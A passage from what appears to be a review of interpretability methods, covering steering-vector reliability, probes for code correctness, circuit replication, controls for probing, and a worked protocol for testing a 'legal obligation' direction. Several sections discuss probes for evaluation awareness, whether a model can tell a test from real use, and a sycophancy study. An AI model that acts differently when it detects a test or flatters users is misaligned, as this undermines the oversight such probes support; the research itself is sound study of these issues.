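Averages can hide a more serious problem in steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets, mostly from the model-written evaluations. Each multiple-choice question has two answers, one of which matches the trait. They made a steering vector from the average difference between the activations for the two answers, then added it at seven strengths λ, from −1.5 to 1.5.

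For each input they measured

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability. They defined steerability as the slope of the line that best fits m as λ increases. If the slope is positive, the vector works as intended. If it's negative, adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely.

All the datasets had a wide range of slopes, and on several of them almost half were negative. In some cases the slopes formed two separate clusters, with one below zero. The letter of the matching answer, A or B, often explained much of this variation, and so did whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a vector raises the slope by c for the trait itself and by b for the letter B, while lowering it by b for the letter A:

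slope = c + b when the matching answer is B, and c − b when it is A

With c = 1 and b = 2, the slopes are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, so the vector appears to work, but it has the opposite effect on every question where the matching answer is A.

Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in their training data, which fixed the confound in the worked example at the start, but the problem here remained. Even with balanced data, a vector can still affect the two letters differently, because the rest of the model can respond differently to each.

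The vectors generalized better to new prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and applied a vector made under different instructions. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets as before the change, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but it was weaker on average, especially in Qwen.

Steerability was also similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. Tan and colleagues conclude that it is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. However, each trait had only one dataset, so we can't tell whether steering is hard because of the trait or because of how the questions test it. Separating the two would take several independently written datasets for each trait, like the multiple sources in *RepBench*.

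*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compares steering vectors made with seven types of prompt for 36 of the model-written evaluations, keeping the traits and questions the same. The vectors from different prompt types pointed in different directions, but their overall performance was similar, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Prompt format therefore explains little of the difference between datasets, which leaves the trait and the questions themselves as possible explanations.

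Braun also found that a steering vector is more likely to be reliable when the differences between the paired activations point in similar directions, and when activations for the two answers are well separated along the vector. He infers that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence fits that explanation, but noisy or inconsistent questions would also make the differences point in different directions.

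### Correct and incorrect code

Code correctness is a useful test case outside the usual concepts because running a program against tests gives a fairly objective label. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a correctness direction in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested it on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and the larger BigCodeBench. For each task, they used the direction to pick the correct program out of four candidates, so random guessing would score 25%.

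The table gives average accuracy for difference of means with different training data. MBPP+ is another set of programming tasks.

| Training data | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Programs from the same benchmark with a single fault added | 19.6% | 47.6% |

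The directions from all four sources performed well above chance on HumanEval, but two of them performed below chance on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that the choice among the first three sources explains 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench but only 18% on HumanEval. Researchers who used only one of these benchmarks could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how much the training data matter, depending on which one they used.

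The last row is surprising because its pairs should have isolated correctness best. In the usual training data, the correct program is the benchmark's own solution and a language model wrote the incorrect one, so the two can also differ in structure, variable names and style. Ribeiro and colleagues removed most of these differences by making one small change to a correct solution, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. They kept only the altered programs that failed the tests.

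The resulting direction was 83.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench, but only 19.6% accurate on the benchmark's usual candidates. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. Using benchmark data to choose it raised accuracy to 32.9%, still far below the 56.7% from ordinary training pairs.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a small fault in a good program differs from judging independently written programs. Authorship may also partly explain why probes did well on the ordinary pairs. If the correct candidate in the test is again the benchmark's own solution, a probe can identify it by its style. But when Ribeiro and colleagues added faulty programs rewritten by another language model, which should restore some of that difference in style, accuracy stayed at 19.0%. Authorship alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap.

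Carefully built contrast pairs can remove confounds, but they can also narrow the concept being probed. The single-fault pairs cover only mistakes that one small edit can produce, and models make many other kinds.

The best way to read the activations also changed with the benchmark. With neutral prompts, averaging the activations over the whole program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, while using the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for averaging. The only choice that was generally better on both benchmarks was using difference of means instead of a method based on the main axis of variation.

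### Do circuits replicate?

Some interpretability researchers look for circuits rather than directions. A circuit is the set of model components that carry out a task. Researchers usually test a claimed circuit by switching off or replacing its components and checking whether the model's performance on the task changes.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks such research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tested it on 30 projects. Ten were attempts by AI agents to repeat published work, ten were open-ended studies by AI agents, and only ten came from human researchers. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the conclusions followed from the results.

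The 90% is not the share of circuits that fail to replicate, because many of the failures were missing packages, broken files or errors in loading a model, which are not evidence about whether the finding is true. The rule for passing was also strict, since a project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the agent's runs. A project with six checks and an independent 90% chance of passing each one in each run would have an 85% chance of failing at least one.

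Other failures did affect the findings. One AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. Repeating the test gave 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. In another study, the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's, yet the report said the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis.

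Bai and colleagues also had the agent check whether findings held for new models, new data or related tasks. Human experts disagreed with some of its verdicts. For example, the agent sometimes accepted a finding as general because early layers played a similar role in another model, but the experts considered this too weak a test.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for two models to have "the same" circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a mechanism found in one model should appear in another. He suggests five ways in which mechanisms might match:

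- They perform the same function.
- They appear at the same stage of training.
- They occupy similar positions in the network.
- They interact with other components in the same way.
- They have a similar geometry in the model's weights or activations.

He tested two of these on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that look back at the previous token. He used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting weights. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, so the mechanism replicated in its timing. It replicated only partly in its position, which varied much more, especially between models of different sizes.

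Trott asks whether results hold on new models rather than new datasets, but the same question applies to directions derived from different data. Braun's vectors from different prompts pointed in different directions but had similar effects.

### Why there is no single replication rate

The table lists what each study tested and how much of it held up. Where a study doesn't report a success rate, the last column gives its closest comparable result.

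| Study | Unit tested | Criterion | Share holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, probes | 94 targets in 12 models | Average AUROC of at least 0.80 on a held-out source | 60% |
| Li and colleagues, steering | Two published experiments | Share of the original effect that remains with new data | 86% and 78% |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 datasets | Sparse autoencoder probe does best on validation data | 12% |
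| Clymer and colleagues | The 15 hardest of 69 changes in data | Clearly better than chance | 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 concepts in each of eight tasks | Average score, used to rank methods | No share; prompting steers best |
| Tan and colleagues | Inputs in 40 datasets | Vector pushes the model the intended way | Little more than half on several datasets |
| Braun | 36 datasets | Agreement between vectors from seven prompt types | No share; similar overall performance |
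| Ribeiro and colleagues | Two programming benchmarks | Accuracy with training data from elsewhere (chance is 25%) | 22% to 44% accuracy |
| Bai and colleagues | 30 research projects | Passes every reproducibility check | Under 10% |
| Trott | Four sizes of model, nine versions each | Same timing and position of attention heads | No share; timing matches better than position |

An average of the last column would have no clear meaning because the results are measured differently. The 12% for Kantamneni and colleagues is the share of datasets on which a new method beat older ones, so a low figure is not evidence that probes fail. Truth probes were measured by their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, which was about 70%. Relation maps were measured by the share of relations in which they matched the model for most subjects, which was 48%.

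The share of results that hold depends on the threshold for success, even within one study. In *RepBench*, 86% of targets pass at an AUROC threshold of 0.60, 60% at 0.80 and 30% at 0.90. The share also depends on whether we count datasets or individual inputs. A steering vector can have the right average effect on a dataset and still fail on almost half of its inputs.

The rates also depend on which cases the researchers included. Clymer and colleagues picked the 15 hardest changes for their benchmark, so 60% is probably too low for the full set of 69. A probe could recognise many of the targets in *RepBench* by their form, which pushes the benchmark's rate up.

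Some of the studies also overlap. Braun used the same steering method as Tan and colleagues, and both studies used the model-written evaluations. Braun chose his datasets because earlier work had found that steering worked on some and failed on others. Averaging the two studies' results would count much of the same evidence twice.

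## Which checks separate a property of the model from a property of the dataset?

No single check can separate a property of the model from a property of the dataset, because each one rules out a different explanation for a probe's success. Training on random labels shows whether the probe can memorise, text-only baselines detect simple cues in the wording, and crossed designs expose confounds that the researcher has thought of. Interventions test whether the model uses a direction, but only on the inputs tried. A probe that has learned the wrong property can pass several of these checks, so it matters which ones are used together.

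### Almost any concept is separable

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings, on the image classifier ResNet-50. Each probe learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and all 148 separated their training images perfectly. We should expect this whatever the labels are, because the layer they probed has far more dimensions than each probe had training images.

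The probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images. To see how much of this depended on the objects themselves, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a new probe to detect the images that each original probe had wrongly flagged. The new probe for "horse", for example, learned from 50 pictures without a horse. These new probes still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the original objects.

This experiment probably overstates the problem, because the original probe chose the images and the new one inherits some of what the original learned. Cows also share features with horses. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can beat chance by 24 points without a single example of its concept.

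### What a random network can do

Kutluozen and colleagues explain why a probe's high accuracy on new data doesn't prove that the network has learned a concept. A wide network with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function, so a linear probe can read out properties that the network never learned.

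In one simulation, the input depended on two hidden numbers, and a probe tried to recover both from a small network. The probe recovered them almost perfectly even when the network had random weights and about 100 units. At 1,024 units, the probe's accuracy was indistinguishable between trained and random networks.

They propose three further tests. Reverse prediction swaps the probe's input and output, and measures how much of the activation the concept explains:

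R²_rev = 1 − average of ‖h(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / average of ‖h(x) − h̄‖²

Here h(x) is the activation, h̄ is its average, z(x) gives the true values of the hidden numbers, and W and μ define the best linear prediction of h from z. At 1,024 units, R²_rev was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.78 for a trained one. It was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights.

Spectral concentration tests whether the hidden numbers account for the main axes of variation in the activations. In the network trained with the penalty, the two main axes followed the two hidden numbers and carried 99.6% of the variation, compared with 25% for the two main axes in the random network.

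The remaining test is transfer between visual styles. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, with people and animals placed in the same way, and probed the image model DINOv3 for their positions. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for a version of the model with random weights. When they predicted activations from positions instead, the trained model scored 0.18 and the random one 0.02. Training had therefore added a lot of structure, but positions explained only a small part of the activations.

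A low reverse score doesn't refute a claim of linear representation as Lee and colleagues define it. If truth had its own coordinate but accounted for 1% of the variation, a probe could be right every time while R²_rev was 0.01. Language models represent many things at once, so we should expect a low score for any one of them. Kutluozen and colleagues haven't yet tried the tests on language models.

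A high reverse score doesn't rule out a confound either. In the earlier two-number example, wording matches truth throughout the training data, so truth labels would predict the activations perfectly even in the model with no truth coordinate. Of the three tests, only transfer can detect the confound, and only if wording no longer matches truth in the new data.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe reads a property from the activations or memorises it word by word. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in the language could help with this, so a probe could only succeed by memorising words. Selectivity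 is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are similarly accurate on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer could have scored nearly as well by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

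A large gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is reassuring, but a small one is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a lookup table with no trained weights would solve the control task for every word it had seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially on a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on both how easily the probe can identify words from the activations and how much it can memorise.

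Researchers still use selectivity for word-level properties, as in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. It is less useful for whole sentences because they rarely appear in both training and test data. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions. Guessing scored 10.0%, a probe trained on shuffled labels 10.6%, a classifier using only word counts 54.6%, and the best probe 63.6%. The best probe therefore beat the shuffled-label baseline by 53 points but the word-count baseline by only 9.

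Shuffling the labels can show that a method of analysis inflates scores, but it can't reveal a confound, because it breaks the label's link to the confound as well as to the concept. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers had scored these probes by the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, in either direction. When Noël randomly swapped the labels used to build one study's directions, the new directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A search over dozens of layers will usually find one where a meaningless direction does well, so the control has to include the same search.

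### What the words alone predict

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels using the text but not the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common label.

Choo, Song and colleagues (*Structured but Silent*, 2026) made the comparison harder to pass by accident. They probed four models for what a user's request would require of an AI assistant: information from outside, some processing of that information, or a change to the outside world. Each requirement is a yes-or-no label, so guessing gets all three right 12.5% of the time. After the usual test, they tried 220 requests whose wording points to a wrong label. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many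 it lists. The title suggests checking live stock, but the answer is already in the request.

| Method | All three labels right, main test | All three labels right, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same, plus short character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings from a separate model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

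On the main test, the probes get 94% accuracy, only 11 points more than the 83% a classifier gets from word counts. The misleading requests separate the methods much better, but Choo and colleagues chose them for cues that should fool a word-based classifier. The probes' accuracy drops by more than 30 points on these requests, which suggests that the probes rely on some of those cues too.

A probe's lead over a text-only classifier also depends on the test set. Tsatsos's harm probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. On prompts from other sources, the lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The evidence is stronger for sentiment, where a method that reads activations had an AUROC of 0.97 in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), compared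 with 0.83 for word counts.

When a probe beats a text-only baseline, the result rules out only the cues that the baseline can learn. A model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe, while a weak one gives the probe an unfair advantage. For example, a classifier trained on word counts from 1,600 requests can't connect "reserve" with "book" unless both words appeared often enough in those requests, but a language model has already learned that they are related. Part of a probe's lead may therefore come from general knowledge of vocabulary. Sentence embeddings are a fairer baseline because they include some of that knowledge.

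A tie between a probe and a word-count classifier is also inconclusive. On the 400 prompts that researchers had used to score evaluation awareness, Noël's word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.993, so no probe could do noticeably better, even if the model represented evaluation perfectly.

### Varying the confound independently

A crossed design includes every combination of the label and a suspected confound, so neither predicts the other. The truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements used this design. So did Jayabahu's mixture of allies and rivals, which meant that truth and the prescribed answer were no longer confounded.

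*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied the idea to evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier probes had learned to separate benchmark questions from users' casual requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. The paper added the two missing combinations, casual evaluation and ordinary use in benchmark format. The casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from a dialogue test set, and the benchmark-format prompts were users' requests that a language model rewrote as exam-style questions. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

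| Prompts | Correct answer | Trained on the usual two groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from a dialogue test set | Evaluation | 0% | 100% |
| Users' casual requests | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned format almost exclusively. The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret, because its training and test prompts came from the same four groups. It could have learned to recognise each group, for instance by the style of the model that rewrote the requests. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are themselves test sets, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Those prompts contain few obvious signs of a test, but the result still suggests that the crossed probe learned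 something narrower than evaluation in general.

Noël paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of describing ordinary use, and used the same tasks for every pair. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores rose with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs and fell for the other 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether scores rise or fall with model size, and choosing a different pair was enough to reproduce either trend.

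More test questions wouldn't have settled the disagreement. With k pairs of wordings and n sets of questions, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = M / (M + A/k + B/n + C/(kn))

where M is the variance due to real differences between models, A the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, B the same for questions, and C the remainder. A was 13 times as large as B. With one pair of wordings, unlimited questions would raise the reliability only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Four models are too few to make these figures precise, but the order of importance was the same in two other model families.

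When full crossing isn't possible, researchers can train a probe as usual and test it on data in which only the confound varies. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) did this with properties such as plausibility, which make a sentence more acceptable without making it more grammatical. The probes responded mainly to grammaticality, but also to these other properties. This method covers only the confounds that researchers think to vary.

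### Changing the activations

Probes can read information that the model isn't currently using. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) followed models as they solved logic problems step by step. The true and false cases of an intermediate result became easiest to separate just before the model wrote it down, then much harder to separate until a later step needed it again. But a trained probe's accuracy stayed high long after the model had computed the result.

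Interventions can test whether a model uses a direction, if the researcher compares them with suitable controls. *Represented but misread* (2026) pushed activations along a truth or authorship direction and compared the effect with pushes of the same length along control directions. It repeated the test at several strengths and included a direction already known to affect the answer. A null result for the other directions would have meant little if this one had also had no effect.

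These controls show that an effect isn't just the result of disturbing the model, but not that it is specific to the concept. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a probe could distinguish sycophantic agreement from agreement with facts, but a steering direction built from both didn't appear to affect one more than the other. A researcher who had measured only sycophancy could have reported a successful intervention on it.

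Edited activations may also be unlike any the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with a wide range of methods, and warns that such an edit can activate normally idle pathways and so appear to confirm a wrong explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common that is.

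Even a flawless intervention applies only to the inputs it was tried on. Let g(h) be the model's preference for one answer, given the activation h. Adding a small multiple α of a direction v changes this preference by about

α × (v · ∇g(h))

where ∇g(h), the gradient, records how sensitive g is to each number in h. The later layers are nonlinear, so the gradient changes with h. Suppose that g multiplies two numbers, h₁ × h₂, and the intervention adds α to h₁. The preference changes by α × h₂. If h₂ is 1 throughout a dataset, the intervention works every time, and on a dataset where h₂ is −1 it has the opposite effect every time. The steering vectors that Tan and colleagues tested often reversed in this way from one input to another. A textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly lists transfer to held-out examples among the requirements for strong evidence, alongside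 several kinds of intervention that agree.

### A protocol for "legal obligation"

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that language models represent legal obligation linearly. By the standard of Lee and colleagues, a testable version has to name a model, a layer, a feature and a population of inputs:

> A linear probe on a sentence's last token, at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, can detect whether the sentence states that someone is legally required to do something. This claim covers English sentences about housing, consumer contracts and employment, in legal or everyday language.

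The researcher also needs a written definition for the hard cases, such as whether a ban counts as an obligation not to act.

One check uses two independent datasets; splitting one collection in half wouldn't be enough. The first dataset could be clauses from real tenancy and consumer contracts, labelled by lawyers. The second could be everyday sentences about the same subjects, written by people who haven't seen the contracts and labelled by different lawyers.

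**Crossed confounds.** Two obvious ones are the word "must" and legal language. Crossing them with the label gives eight groups.

| Wording | Obligation | No obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, with "must" | The tenant must pay the deposit within seven days. | The notice must have arrived on Monday, since the tenant replied that day. |
| Legal, without "must" | The tenant is liable for the cost of repairs. | The tenant may renew the lease. |
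| Everyday, with "must" | You must give them a refund, because it's the law. | You must try the bakery next door. |
| Everyday, without "must" | Your landlord has to fix the boiler. | You could paint the kitchen yourself. |

These groups still wouldn't separate legal duties from moral ones, so the negatives also have to include sentences such as "You must apologise to your sister". Each additional two-way confound doubles the number of groups. Five confounds would give 64 groups, or 3,200 sentences at 50 per group. Crossing the two or three most likely confounds and testing the others separately is more practical.

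As baselines, the researcher trains word-count and sentence-embedding classifiers on the same sentences, and a probe on a copy of the model with random weights. The researcher also trains a nonlinear probe, and chooses the layer for shuffled labels by the same procedure as for the real ones. That procedure should use only training data, as in *Why2Speak* (2026).

The researcher keeps one domain, sentences about employment, out of training and out of every decision about layers, prompts and settings, then tests on it once at the end.

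**Conditions for failure.** The exact thresholds below are a matter of judgement, but the researcher should publish them before looking at any results.

| Test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| Train on contracts and test on everyday sentences, then the reverse | AUROC is below 0.80 either way |
| Obligations without "must" against non-obligations with it | AUROC is below 0.70 |
| Employment sentences | AUROC is below 0.80 |
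| Employment sentences, compared with the best text-only classifier | The probe's lead is below 0.05 |

There is good reason to fix all this in advance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed one model's behaviour on one task in thousands of defensible ways, and 73% of pairs of analyses led to different conclusions. Of the two most common conclusions, one traced the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. That study concerned circuits, but probing involves many similar choices. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that a claim with a published threshold can't be quietly replaced by a weaker one after it fails. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), for example, the effect of steering grew steadily with its strength but still fell short of criteria fixed beforehand. Without those criteria, it would have been easy to report the result as a success.

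The test set also has to be large enough to show whether a score clears the thresholds. With 100 obligations and 100 non-obligations, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the low end of its range would barely clear 0.80. With 200 of each, the margin is about 0.04. The real uncertainty is larger because sentences from the same handbook resemble one another.

If the probe fails on employment sentences but a new linear probe trained on them succeeds, the model represents obligation in both domains, but the original training data didn't reveal a single direction that works for both. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the failure is evidence against a linear representation. If no probe succeeds, the researcher should check whether the model can answer questions about the same sentences, since it may not understand them.

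To claim that the model also uses the direction, the researcher would need to test an intervention on both datasets. Moving a sentence's representation along the direction should change the model's answer to "Is this legally required?" more than moving it the same distance in a random direction does, and should not change its answer to "Is this a good idea?"

Noël's main experiments, with 36 pairs of wordings and ten small models, took about six hours on a single consumer graphics card. Paying lawyers to write and label the sentences would cost far more than the computing, so it is tempting to have a language model do it instead.

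But machine-written data can introduce new confounds. In Devbunova's study, some rewritten requests included unrequested answers. With these answers left in, the usual probe misclassified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After she removed them, it misclassified 94% to 95%, so the answers had obscured much of the format problem. Choo and colleagues reduced the risk by generating all eight combinations for each scenario and keeping them together in either the training or the test data, but they acknowledge that this can't exclude every stylistic shortcut. For legal obligation, the same model should write both the positive and negative examples, and people should write the employment sentences.
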